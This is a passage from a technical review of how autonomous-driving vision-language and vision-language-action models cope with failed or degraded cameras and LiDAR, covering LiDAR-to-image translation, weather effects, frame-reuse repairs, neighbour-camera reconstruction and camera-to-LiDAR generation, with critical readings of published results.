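
Medical imaging research offers a way to sort these errors by whether software can detect them. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) inserted false structures into brain scans restored from simulated low-quality measurements. Some of these structures contradicted the measurements, but others were consistent with them.

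Software can check a restored scan by degrading it in the same way as the original and comparing the result with the measurement. Ordinary restored scans had an error of 0.006 on this check. False structures that contradicted the measurement had an error of 0.039, so the check caught them. False structures that fitted the measurement had an error of only 0.003, lower than that of ordinary scans, because the method had made them consistent with it.

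Some errors in a generated image contradict the LiDAR data, such as a car in a lane where the LiDAR measured bare asphalt. Software could find this error by estimating distances from the image and comparing them with the laser points. Comparing the image with the LiDAR data cannot reveal a green light drawn in place of a red one, because both colours fit the data equally well.

People may not notice either kind of error. When Kim and colleagues mixed the altered scans with ordinary ones, two experts told them apart with 50.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. The researchers had designed the errors to look real and tested only two experts, but the result is a reason not to rely on engineers to find errors by looking through sample images.

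### LiDAR in fog, rain and snow

Even an accurate translator can also produce a misleading image when the LiDAR data is wrong, and fog is the clearest case. A typical LiDAR records only the two or three strongest peaks in the light returning along each ray as points. Fog droplets close to the sensor can produce stronger peaks than the car behind them, and the LiDAR then discards the car's return.

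*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi et al., 2026) measured this in a car park with a fog machine and one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres away. The researchers used a research LiDAR that records the whole returning signal, so they could look for returns that an ordinary sensor would discard. They grouped the recordings by how much of the objects' clear-weather signal remained.

| Signal remaining | Object's return among the two strongest peaks | Among the three strongest |
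|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40–70% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

In the thickest fog, the object's return was the strongest peak for only 11.6 per cent of rays. Natural fog is usually more even than a dense patch from a fog machine, so these losses may not apply directly to a foggy motorway. However, the vehicles were very close, and a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds.

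The droplets also create false points, which *IDSOR* (2026) describes as dense near the sensor and sparse farther away in rain and snow. In fog they can form a ring around the LiDAR, according to *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), which also found that rain affects LiDAR much more than radar. Because a translator keeps the nearest point at each pixel, a droplet can hide a car behind it. Densification could then spread the droplet's depth over the surrounding pixels.

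Rain can also make dark objects almost invisible to lidar. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day, a white one with a normal set of points and a black one with almost none. DepthVision's densification would fill the gap with the depth of whatever was nearest, perhaps the road or the white car. The translator could then draw a clear lane where the black car is.

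Changes around an object matter too. *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) added simulated fog to LiDAR scans, either only to the points on vehicles or only to the points around them. The LiDAR detectors had correctly found 22,642 vehicles in clear weather. They missed 9,703 of these when only the points on the vehicles changed, and 5,774 when only the surroundings did. In snow, changes to the surroundings did more harm than changes to the vehicles. A translator also uses the surroundings to interpret an object, so it might draw a car badly even if every point on the car is correct.

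Despite these failures, heavier snowfall does not always make detection worse. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five LiDAR detectors on winter recordings from Michigan, where falling snow made up 9 per cent of the points on average and 28 per cent at worst. Detection improved as snowfall increased, and they found the same trend in a Canadian dataset. Removing the snow points improved the Michigan results further, so the falling snow itself was harmful. However, cars in the snowiest scenes returned more points, which may explain why detection improved.

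Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow makes cars slightly larger and less mirror-like, so more light returns to the sensor. They haven't confirmed this, and the snowiest scenes may have been easier in other ways. Even if they are right, a translator could have trouble because snow hides the surfaces whose intensities the translator learned to colour. Bad weather in general also shifts intensity values, according to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026).

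The published tests of DepthVision and Cyclops vary the light but not the weather. Their good results at night are therefore no evidence that they would work in fog or heavy rain, which are also likely to degrade camera images.

### Misaligned sensors

The translator depends on the sensors keeping the same relative position as in its training pairs. If the LiDAR turns by one degree, everything in the generated image shifts by about 17 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If a gate blends the generated image with the camera image, the same car can appear twice, with overlapping outlines.

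*RobusTor3D* (Yang, Yin and colleagues) measures how much misalignment harms conventional detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras. Simulated misalignment lowered the average precision of four detectors trained on well-aligned data from 87–88 to 54–65 for cars, and from 58–67 to 40–50 for pedestrians.

These detectors compare features from the two sensors point by point, so misalignment disrupts them directly. A translator that uses only LiDAR avoids that conflict, and its image should at least be consistent with itself. The danger is that the image looks right even when objects in it are misplaced. A VLM might describe the scene well, while a VLA plans a path around a car 50 metres ahead that is actually almost a metre to one side of where it appears.

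Misalignment during data collection would be harder to correct. The translator would learn the offset as if it were part of the scene, and tests on pairs with the same offset wouldn't reveal it.

### False and missing points from an attacker

An attacker can direct laser light at a LiDAR to create points where there is no object, or to stop the sensor from recording real points. False points could make a car brake unnecessarily, and missing points could hide an obstacle.

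Translating the point cloud into an image could make such an attack more convincing. A rough cluster of false points might look odd to software that examines the point cloud, because it may lack the gap in measurements that a real car leaves behind it by blocking the laser. Densification and translation could add the missing detail and turn the cluster into an ordinary-looking car with windows and a number plate. If real points were missing, the translator could also fill the hole with road.

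Comparing the generated image with a LiDAR detector's output offers little protection against an attack that adds false LiDAR points, because both use the same corrupted data and may contain the same false car. Radar or a working camera would be a better check. The published DepthVision and Cyclops tests don't include attacks, so they don't show whether a translator would amplify false points or smooth them away.

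### A clean picture from a bad measurement

A dark or muddy photograph is visibly degraded, and DriveBench found that some VLMs become more cautious when the question mentions the damage. A generated daytime image shows no sign of a problem, even when the LiDAR has missed a black car in the rain. The driving model then receives a bright, sharp image of an empty lane, and a monitor that checks images for darkness or blur would not flag it.

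Nobody appears to have measured whether generated images make a driving VLM overconfident. The DepthVision tests scored the models' answers but not their confidence, and the Cyclops tests didn't involve a VLM. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini hardly became more uncertain when a generated image replaced infrared data, but LLaVA-1.5's calibration improved with pictures generated from written descriptions. Those descriptions matched the scene, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the description is wrong.

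A fairly simple direct test would be to delete the LiDAR points on one car, generate the image, and ask a VLM whether the lane is clear. Researchers could then compare the VLM's confidence on this image with its confidence on the dark photograph, or on an image generated from the complete scan. If the altered scan led to confident wrong answers, they could next add a sentence to the prompt explaining that the image came from LiDAR and its colours are guesses, and identifying the areas with few measurements.

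## Filling lost camera regions from earlier frames and other cameras

If a car has mud on one lens, it usually still has real camera data from the frames that camera recorded earlier and from the cameras on either side. Both sources contain measured colours, which LiDAR can't supply. But the earlier frames don't show what has changed since, and the neighbouring cameras cover only the edges of the missing view.

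In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song used earlier frames to repair camera images for three driving VLAs. They first identified the kind of damage that makes the planned paths dangerous, then compared their repairs with those of restoration and inpainting networks.

### The same dirt on and off the hazard

Whole-image corruption tests can't separate bad plans caused by a generally poor picture from those caused by losing the one car or pedestrian that matters. Guo and Song built the HIDE benchmark to separate the two. It has 691 moments from nuScenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was no more than 35 metres ahead and close to the path the human driver then took. The nearest of these road users was a car in 429 moments and a pedestrian in 170, and the median distance to it was 18.8 metres.

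The researchers drew artificial glare or a dark, blurred disc of dirt over this hazard. In a matched version, they moved the damage to the far side of the frame, at the same height and strength, so the hazard stayed visible. At the strength used in the main tests, the disc covered 34 per cent of the image. They also simulated fog, rain and the overexposed frame that a camera records when leaving a tunnel.

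The main VLA in the tests was AutoVLA, which is built on a VLM with 3 billion parameters. It receives four frames from each of three forward-facing cameras, covering the last 1.5 seconds, and plans five seconds ahead. Software checked whether the car's outline would overlap with the hazard's recorded position at any point along the planned path, which never happened on the human drivers' paths. The table gives AutoVLA's collision rates in per cent, with the damage in all four frames unless stated otherwise.

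| Damage | Collision rate | Change from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | – |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9 | +4.8 (3.1 to 6.8) |
| Same dirt elsewhere | 16.9 | +0.7 (−0.9 to 2.5) |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9 | +3.8 (2.0 to 5.7) |
| Same glare elsewhere | 15.7 | −0.4 (−2.2 to 1.5) |
| Strong glare over the hazard | 20.9 | +4.8 (2.8 to 7.0) |
| Strong glare over the hazard, latest frame only | 16.6 | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.5) |
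| Fog | 20.2 | +4.1 (1.9 to 6.2) |
| Rain | 16.6 | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.5) |

For AutoVLA, then, the position of the damage mattered far more than its presence. Dirt over the hazard caused collisions in 39 scenes that had been safe with clean images. AutoVLA evidently planned as if the hidden stretch of road were empty, since its new path was longer than the clean-image path in 36 of those scenes and 5.4 metres longer on average across all 39.

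The high collision rate on clean images, 16 per cent, partly reflects the benchmark. The breakdown by speed implies that about 83 per cent of those collisions come from scenes in which the car was standing still. Typically, the car is waiting behind another, plans to pull away, and reaches the car in front 4 or 5 seconds later. Stationary scenes also account for about 60 per cent of the extra collisions caused by dirt over the hazard. This affects how to judge the repair, because an earlier frame from a stationary camera is almost as good as a new one.

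Glare in only the latest frame did hardly any harm, presumably because AutoVLA could still find the hazard in the three earlier frames. A VLA that receives several frames therefore needs little help with a half-second fault, but does need it once the fault affects every input frame. By then, the last clean frame is already old.

### Two other VLAs, and real night scenes

In contrast to AutoVLA, Qwen-Drive-1.0 planned a path 1.10 metres shorter over five seconds when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate hardly changed from 2.4 per cent on clean images. In fog, its collision rate rose by 8.7 percentage points and its path became slightly longer. The model seems to plan more cautiously when part of the image is missing, but not when the whole image is evenly faded.

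Qwen-Drive is also an exception to the paper's claim that damage away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged. Moderate glare on the far side of the frame raised its collision rate by a statistically significant 2.8 points.

Impromptu-VLA, which reads a single front image and plans three seconds ahead, had no collisions in its 134 scenes. Its planned path was 0.62 metres longer with dirt over the hazard and 0.42 metres longer with dirt elsewhere, so most of the change may be unrelated to the hazard, but a direct comparison of the two dirt positions showed a small effect of 0.17 metres.

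Guo and Song then added the dirt to about 1,000 real night recordings. Moving it from the far side of the frame onto the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.4 points for AutoVLA and 9.0 for Qwen-Drive. Qwen-Drive still shortened its path by 0.51 metres at night, but evidently not by enough. A VLA that slows down when it loses part of the view during the day may therefore still need the image repaired at night.

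### How temporal reference fill works

The repair, temporal reference fill (TRF), stores the last clean frame from each camera and compares every new frame with it. Like a translator, TRF sits in front of a frozen VLA, but it has no learned parameters.

TRF divides both frames into blocks about 40 pixels wide and looks for two signs of damage. The first is new saturation: more than half of a block's pixels are now almost fully bright, but fewer than a fifth were in the clean frame. The second is lost texture. If E is the average strength of the brightness edges in a block, TRF flags the block when

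$$E_{\text{new}} < 0.35\,E_{\text{clean}} \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{clean}} > \tau$$

The threshold τ excludes the 30 per cent of the image with the least detail in the clean frame, such as sky and smooth road. These two checks can detect glare and fog, which DepthVision's brightness gate would miss, but they did not detect the simulated rain.

TRF ignores flagged patches smaller than 1 per cent of the image. If no others remain, it passes on the new frame. If the remaining patches cover a quarter of the image or less, it fills them from the clean frame and softens the edges. If they cover more, it discards the new frame and passes on the whole clean frame, because a big patch from an older viewpoint would leave obvious seams.

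For small repairs, TRF first warps the earlier frame to match the current viewpoint, treating the scene as a flat surface. This is accurate for the road and distant buildings, but it stretches nearby cars. In a test of region filling, leaving out the warp lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 19.0 to 17.0 per cent under strong glare and from 18.2 to 17.5 per cent with dirt.

On the 600 scenes used for development, the full method lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent when dirt covered the hazard. It removed 42 collisions and caused 12 new ones, and the approximate 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Because the dirt covered about a third of the image, TRF mostly substituted the whole earlier frame. Filling only the damaged region gave a collision rate of 18.0 per cent, and substituting the earlier frame whenever anything looked damaged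 gave 15.8 per cent.

The most effective part of this repair deliberately freezes the camera image. When all four input frames are damaged, the VLA receives the same old picture four times. Unlike in an accidental freeze, the software has a record of the picture's age and could slow the car accordingly.

TRF doesn't use that age, and the published algorithm sets no maximum for it, which could cause trouble on the road. TRF updates the stored frame only when it detects no damage at all, but it flagged more than 2 per cent of the image in 60 per cent of clean frames, mostly because the scene had changed. A working camera might therefore go for some time without an update. As the stored frame ages, the scene will differ from it more, and once the difference exceeds a quarter of the image, the VLA would repeatedly get the old frame. The tests don't reveal this problem because they always used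 a frame from two seconds earlier.

### The fog variant

Earlier frames are little use in fog because they are usually foggy too. Guo and Song therefore designed TRF-G, a variant of TRF that handles fog separately. If TRF-G flags more than half of the image and less than a tenth of that area is newly saturated, it classifies the frame as foggy and tries to remove the haze from it. Otherwise it works like TRF, but without the warp.

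The haze removal uses the dark channel prior, a method that predates large neural networks. In a clear outdoor photograph, nearly every small area contains a pixel that is dark in at least one colour. Haze brightens those pixels, so the method uses their brightness to estimate how much haze to subtract.

In the development tests, ordinary TRF lowered Qwen-Drive's collision rate in fog from 11.7 to 4.0 per cent. But the stored frame apparently came from just before the simulated fog began, and real fog seldom arrives within two seconds. In the later test, the stored frame was also foggy, and the collision rate was 7.2 per cent with ordinary TRF, 5.2 without any repair and 4.2 with TRF-G. Fog alone did not significantly raise either VLA's collision rate in that test, so TRF-G's haze removal had no harm to undo, and the result shows only that TRF-G avoids making things worse.

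### Old frames against restoration and inpainting

For the main comparison, Guo and Song used 599 new scenes and fixed the methods and statistical tests in advance. The methods included four learned models. AdaIR and MoCE-IR repair several kinds of damage using a single image, and Flare7K++ removes lens flare from night images. ProPainter fills masked areas of a video by following the motion between frames, and it received the same clean earlier frame as TRF. The table gives collision rates in per cent when the damage covers the hazard.

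| Repair | AutoVLA, dirt | AutoVLA, strong glare | Qwen-Drive, dirt | Qwen-Drive, strong glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Dark channel prior | 25.4 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| AdaIR | 26.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| MoCE-IR | 26.2 | 23.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Flare7K++ | 26.9 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| ProPainter | 24.2 | 23.9 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Old frame whenever damage is detected | 23.3 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
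| TRF | 22.7 | 23.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| TRF-G | 21.5 | 23.4 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

The paper gives significance tests but no intervals. For AutoVLA with dirt, TRF-G was significantly better than every other method in the table, and it beat no repair by 4.1 points, or about 24 scenes. With glare, TRF-G's improvement for AutoVLA was not significant, and MoCE-IR did marginally better. For Qwen-Drive with dirt, TRF-G nearly halved the rate. The crude old-frame rule did slightly better, and ProPainter was not significantly worse.

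On clean images, TRF-G changed the rate from 19.8 to 20.7 per cent for AutoVLA and from 5.2 to 4.3 per cent for Qwen-Drive. Neither change was significant. TRF-G took 127 milliseconds per frame on one CPU core, while the learned models took 185 to 214 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

The methods in the table had different information, so the results don't establish that real images are better than generated ones. The single-image networks received only a frame in which the hazard was hidden, so at best they could fill the gap with plausible road. The three methods that did best with dirt all had the old frame, as did ProPainter. The comparison therefore shows the value of having some record of the hazard. None of the methods had LiDAR data, so it doesn't show whether an old photograph is better than an image generated from a current LiDAR scan. Since nuScenes includes LiDAR, researchers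 could add that method to the comparison.

### When copying beats generating

Research outside VLAs helps explain the pattern. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) covered 10 to 30 per cent of driving images with simulated paint, stickers and mud, then counted how many objects a conventional detector still found. It found 59 per cent of them in the damaged images, 67 per cent after repair with the inpainting network LaMa, and 97 per cent after the researchers copied the missing pixels from a clean image. After repair with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, it found only 34 per cent and reported almost as many false objects as real ones.

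The 97 per cent is an upper limit, because they repaired the damaged frame with pixels from the clean version of the same frame. When they shifted the clean image by 2 pixels before copying, the figure dropped to 80 per cent. With a shift of 20 pixels it was 60 per cent, about the same as with no repair. Seen from a moving car, nearby objects shift by far more than 20 pixels in two seconds. TRF probably avoids this problem because it replaces the whole frame, so cars appear complete, and because a planner can use a car's approximate position.

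To measure where generation is worth its risks, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal*, removed objects from ordinary videos and separated the hidden pixels that other frames reveal from those that no frame reveals. For background visible within five frames, the best diffusion model and a network that copies pixels along the estimated motion had similar LPIPS scores (0.172 and 0.169, where lower is better). For background that was never visible, the diffusion model scored clearly better (0.302 versus 0.360).

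Giving a generator real pixels is difficult in practice, though it should combine the strengths of copying and generation. When Qi and colleagues fed copied colours into two diffusion models, using motion estimated from the damaged video, one model did not improve and the other got worse. As with TRF's warp, the hard part is working out where the old pixels belong in the current frame.

In one study of robot arms, however, image restoration worked without earlier frames. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network to restore damaged images for frozen VLAs. When black lines hid half of the picture, the network raised one VLA's success rate from 2 to 87 per cent. But it had trained on images of the same ten tasks used in the test, so it could have learned what each workspace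 looks like. A network restoring road images would have much less opportunity to do that. The robot-arm network also lowered a second VLA's success rate on clean images from 43 to 33 per cent.

### The cost of a two-second-old picture

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) has moved 20 metres since it captured a two-second-old frame. A parked van that was 35 metres away in that frame is now 15 metres away. Braking at 4 metres per second squared from this speed takes 12.5 metres, so the car must start braking within a quarter of a second to avoid the van. If it continues at the same speed, it will hit the van in 1.5 seconds, and the frame, if it isn't updated, will still show the van 35 metres away.

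The problem is worse with pedestrians. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, enough to step out from between parked cars into the lane. The old frame would still show an empty lane, which may be more dangerous than a visibly dirty image.

The HIDE scenes seldom test this. The median speed was 1.9 metres per second, so a typical reference came from less than 4 metres back, and in more than a third of the scenes the car was stationary. Guo and Song report the effect of the damage by speed, but not the effect of the repair. It would also help to know how TRF performs when the hazard was not yet visible in the old frame, since it should fail there.

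The scoring is also open-loop, and the other road users followed their recorded tracks whatever the VLA planned. In real driving, the car would follow the planned path, the reference would get older, and the next plan would start from a worse position.

*SWIFT* (2026), a paper on faster driving models, gives some idea of how quickly such errors can build up in closed-loop driving. It delayed a planner's commands in the CARLA simulator, so that each one was based on an old view. The driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with one second. Two seconds is twice the longest delay in that test, but the comparison is rough because the planner also made fewer decisions as the delay grew, whereas a VLA with TRF still receives its current speed and can replan at the normal rate.

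A LiDAR-generated image like Cyclops's is about 0.3 seconds old, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. The generated image could show the pedestrian, but the old photograph has better colours and lettering. Guo and Song suggest using LiDAR depth to move nearby hazards in the old frame to their current positions. Even without that, the software could check the old frame against the LiDAR and reject it if laser points now come from an object where the frame shows empty road.

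### Reconstructing a view from its neighbours

When a camera fails completely, the cameras beside it still record the current scene. *M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to make a vision network without a language model more robust. The network divides the space around the car into cells half a metre wide and predicts whether each one is occupied and by what, for example road, car or pedestrian.

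The six cameras on a nuScenes car form a ring, and each view overlaps slightly with the next. M²-Occ uses this overlap to predict the features that the network would have computed from a missing image, rather than the image's pixels. It takes a strip of features from the adjoining edge of each neighbouring view, places the strips at the two ends of the missing view, and fills the middle with a learned placeholder. A small transformer then predicts the features of the entire view. M²-Occ is trained by hiding cameras at random and penalising the difference between the predicted and real features.

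A second module stores a prototype $m_k$, an average feature vector, for each class k. It adds these to the features x of every cell in proportion to the estimated probability P(k) of each class:

$$x' = x + \sum_k P(k)\,m_k$$

This step makes a blurred shape that is probably a car more like a typical car. If the shape is something else, the step reinforces the mistake.

Lin and colleagues added both modules to an existing network, SurroundOcc, and removed cameras at random. The table gives overlap with the true scene, from 0 to 100, first for occupied space of any kind and then averaged over the classes.

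| Cameras lost | Occupied space, SurroundOcc | Occupied space, M²-Occ | Classes, SurroundOcc | Classes, M²-Occ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 26.2 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With all six cameras, SurroundOcc scored 31.2 for identifying occupied space and 17.2 for classifying what occupied it. With one camera lost, M²-Occ recovered more than half of SurroundOcc's drop in score on both measures. With three lost, it recovered 55 per cent of the drop for occupied space but only 23 per cent for classification. With five lost, it recovered 38 per cent and 8 per cent, respectively.

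The occupied-space score in the last row is suspiciously high. With one camera left, only two of the five missing views have a working neighbour, and only on one side. For the other three, the network starts with only placeholders. It probably filled them with the layout of an average street, which often overlaps with the real one. This overlap raises the score without providing much information about the actual street.

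The per-class results support this suspicion. With the rear camera missing, the score for road surface rose from 28.1 to 34.2, but the scores for pedestrians and traffic cones fell from 8.7 to 6.0 and from 7.4 to 5.5, respectively. For a planner, a more complete road surface does not make up for missing more pedestrians.

When the researchers added the modules to a second network, TPVFormer, pedestrian scores did improve, from 17.1 to 26.7 with the rear camera missing. However, they improved almost as much with all six cameras working, from 19.6 to 28.9, so reconstructing the missing view can't be the main reason.

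The extra work also takes time. SurroundOcc needed 0.50 seconds per scene, and M²-Occ needed 0.77 with one camera missing and 1.25 with five.

### Why the middle is hardest

Neighbouring cameras capture the edges of a missing view, but no other camera captures its middle. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for 3D object detection, also fills in missing views from their neighbours. It worked best when it took 12 per cent of the view's width from each neighbour and treated the remaining 76 per cent as unknown, though other values from 60 to 80 per cent for the unknown part worked nearly as well.

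For a 1,600-pixel-wide front camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the unknown part is 24 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, which is wide enough to contain an ordinary street and its pavements. The edge strips would show mainly buildings, and the car ahead, the traffic light and anyone crossing would fall in the unknown part.

With the front camera missing, Chen and colleagues raised the PETRv2 detector's score from 30.2 to 32.6. The score was 39.8 when all cameras worked, so they recovered about a quarter of the loss. Vehicles near the edges of the view became easier to detect, but small and distant ones in the middle did not. Part of the improvement came from training PETRv2 with cameras missing. On average over the six cameras, this training raised the score from 31.2 to 33.7, and reconstructing the view added only 1.3 points more.

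Using more cameras doesn't solve the problem. *SafeMap* (2025), a method for building road maps from camera images, uses all the remaining views instead of just the edges of the neighbouring views, but if the front camera is lost, none of them faces straight ahead. In the *M-BEV* tests, using all the views was slightly worse than using the two neighbours.

Earlier frames can help more with the rear view than with the front. When a car overtakes a lorry, its front and side cameras record the lorry before it appears in the rear view, but when the car is moving forwards, objects ahead normally enter the front view first. If the front camera fails, the best sources for the middle of its view are its last frames, which become increasingly outdated, and the LiDAR, which still measures that area.

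## Generating LiDAR data when the LiDAR fails

Some driving models need LiDAR as well as cameras, so they lose an input when the LiDAR fails, even in daylight. A translator can then work in the opposite direction and generate LiDAR points from camera images. The cameras still measure colour, such as whether a light is red, but the translator has to infer every distance.

### What models lose with the LiDAR

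Without LiDAR, *AppleVLM*'s driving score fell from 59.2 to 33.6, mostly because it committed more infractions. Its penalty factor fell from 0.89 to 0.61, while the share of the route it completed fell from 67.1 to 55.1 per cent.

In some designs, a LiDAR failure could also affect the information the model gets from its cameras. According to *LMGenDrive* (2026), earlier driving language models such as LMDrive encode the LiDAR scan as queries that collect information from the camera images. An empty scan might therefore produce poor queries, and the language model would receive less information from the images even if the cameras were working properly.

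Losing a sensor can badly degrade conventional 3D detectors. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed one sensor at a time from detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras. The scores are mean average precision on nuScenes, out of 100.

| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
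| BEVFusion-MIT, trained with sensors hidden at random | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

The unmodified detector found nothing without LiDAR, even though all six cameras worked. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 from the same images. Modality dropout alone recovered only part of that performance, and it lowered the score by more than ten points when the cameras and LiDAR both worked.

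Zhang, Wang and Zuo's remedy, Grace-BEV, adds a second path that works out where image features belong without using LiDAR. The researchers train this path on cameras alone before they train the detector to combine it with the rest. When they trained everything together from the start, the detector scored only 4.8 without LiDAR. The finished version adds 0.05 milliseconds per frame, far less than any translator. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes an even simpler design that skips the fusion step when a sensor is missing and passes on the other sensor's features.

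Generated points can't contain more information about the road than the images they came from, so a score in the 30s or low 40s is a realistic target for them too. Their possible advantage, as in the LiDAR-to-camera direction, is that engineers could keep using a frozen model without retraining it.

### Distance from two cameras

A single photograph doesn't determine distance, because a car twice as large and twice as far away produces the same picture. A network has to rely on clues such as perspective and the usual size of cars. Two cameras mounted side by side provide a measurement, since a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one. This shift is the disparity d, in pixels, and the distance is

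$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. A small disparity error Δd therefore causes a distance error of about

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\Delta d$$

If a stereo pair has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its cameras are half a metre apart, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels. A half-pixel error in disparity changes the estimated distance by 0.1 metres. At 50 metres, the disparity is 10 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by about 2.5 metres, 25 times as much at five times the distance. A LiDAR's error typically stays within a few centimetres over most of its range.

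Distance errors that vary from frame to frame also distort speed estimates. If the error changes by 1 metre between two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart, a parked car appears to move at 36 km/h.

### A translator for live LiDAR failures

Lu, Pang and Zhou (2025) designed the translator in *Geometry-Aware Cross-Modal Translation with Temporal Consistency for Robust Multi-Sensor Fusion* to run in a car while a sensor isn't working. Its generator is a U-Net trained against a discriminator, much like DepthVision's, but it turns the left camera's image into the right camera's view. A stereo network called PSMNet then finds the disparities between the two images, and software converts those disparities into 3D points.

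However, a generated right-hand image contains no measured shift. The car's disparity comes from the generator, so the distance is a single-camera estimate. Elsewhere in the paper, PSMNet receives two real images, and the description of a LiDAR-failure test also mentions a camera pair. It is therefore unclear how much of the reported accuracy depends on real stereo measurements.

During training, the software compares the generated points with a real LiDAR scan at full, half and quarter resolution. The main comparison is the Chamfer distance, which averages how far each point is from the nearest point in the other set. For generated points P and real points Q, the loss is

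$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises points in empty space, and the second penalises gaps where there should be points. Squaring the distances would give a result in square metres, but Lu and colleagues report metres, so their published scores presumably use unsquared distances. Two other losses compare the directions surfaces face and the edges in the right-hand image. Using one resolution instead of three raised the Chamfer distance from 0.086 to 0.142 metres, and adding a fourth didn't help.

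To reduce flicker, the translator uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. The training loss penalises differences between the generated and real right-hand images that don't move with the scene. Like the stability term in Cyclops, it doesn't penalise an error that moves steadily with the scene.

Finally, a network estimates a variance σ² for each point, covering both noise in the data and gaps in what the network has learned. The weight of a generated point is

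$$w = e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}$$

with γ = 2.3. A variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.79, and a variance of 1 gives 0.10. Some text versions of the article drop the minus sign, which would give the second point a weight of about 10 and make the most doubtful points count the most. The exponent has to be negative to do what the researchers describe.

This weighting makes sense when some real LiDAR points remain. When none remain, reducing the weight of a doubtful point leaves a gap that a planner could wrongly treat as free space.

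### Good scores with conflicting figures

Lu and colleagues tested the translator on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI-360, and on their own recordings of sensor failures, which aren't public. The table shows their main comparison. Map mIoU is a score out of 100 for how well a network labels the surroundings as seen from above.

| Method | Chamfer distance, KITTI-360 (m) | Chamfer distance, nuScenes (m) | Map mIoU | Frames per second |
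|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR4D | 0.144 | 0.323 | 67.4 | 6 |
| GS-LiDAR | 0.138 | 0.312 | 69.8 | 8 |
| SAMFusion | 0.156 | 0.334 | 72.3 | 11 |
| PARA-Drive | 0.149 | 0.329 | 75.2 | 14 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.096 | 0.298 | 79.3 | 17 |

The headline 35 per cent reduction in Chamfer distance is relative to PARA-Drive. Compared with GS-LiDAR, the strongest other baseline on this measure, the reduction is 30 per cent on KITTI-360 and under 5 per cent on nuScenes. The baselines were also built for other tasks. LiDAR4D reconstructs LiDAR scans from new viewpoints, SAMFusion detects objects with several sensors, and PARA-Drive is a complete driving system. An ordinary stereo network would have been a more useful baseline because it would have shown what the generator adds.

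The bigger problem is that the paper gives two values for most of its main results:

| Measure | Main comparison | Introduction or component tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance (m) | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| Map mIoU | 79.3 | 89.3 |
| Frames per second | 17 | 27 |
| Map overlap between successive frames | 0.727 | 0.927 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.034 |

Each pair differs by a single digit, which suggests typing errors but doesn't show which values are right. In the article's published peer-review record, a reviewer asked about the two speeds. Lu and colleagues replied that 17 frames per second was correct, but one table in the final version still lists 27. At 17 frames per second, the translator takes 59 milliseconds per frame on an NVIDIA Orin, a computer made for cars. That is fast enough to be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels only 0.8 metres in that time.

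The error analysis is also inconsistent. It reports a median error of 0.067 metres, but it has 78.3 per cent of points within 0.05 metres, which would make the median smaller than 0.05 metres.

Even a correct Chamfer distance of 0.086 metres wouldn't mean that cars are within 9 centimetres of their true positions. A road point generated a metre too far away still lands on the road, close to another real point. Small objects also barely affect the score. If a scan has 30,000 points and the translator omits a pedestrian who should account for ten of them, each about a metre from the nearest generated point, the score rises by only 0.0003 metres. The same reviewer asked for a separate test on moving objects, but Lu and colleagues considered it beyond the scope of the paper.

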